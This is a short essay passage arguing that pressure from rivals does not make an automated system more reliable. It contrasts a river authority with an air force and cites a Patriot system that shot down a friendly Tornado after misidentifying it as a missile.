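Whether rivals are a reason to adopt a system early depends on who they are. A river authority loses little if the next valley adopts a system first, and it can learn from that valley's mistakes. An air force facing a faster enemy has more to lose by waiting. But pressure from an enemy doesn't make the air force's system any better at telling a missile from a friendly aircraft. The Patriot system that shot down a friendly Tornado during the Iraq war was fast enough, but the aircraft was misidentified as a missile.
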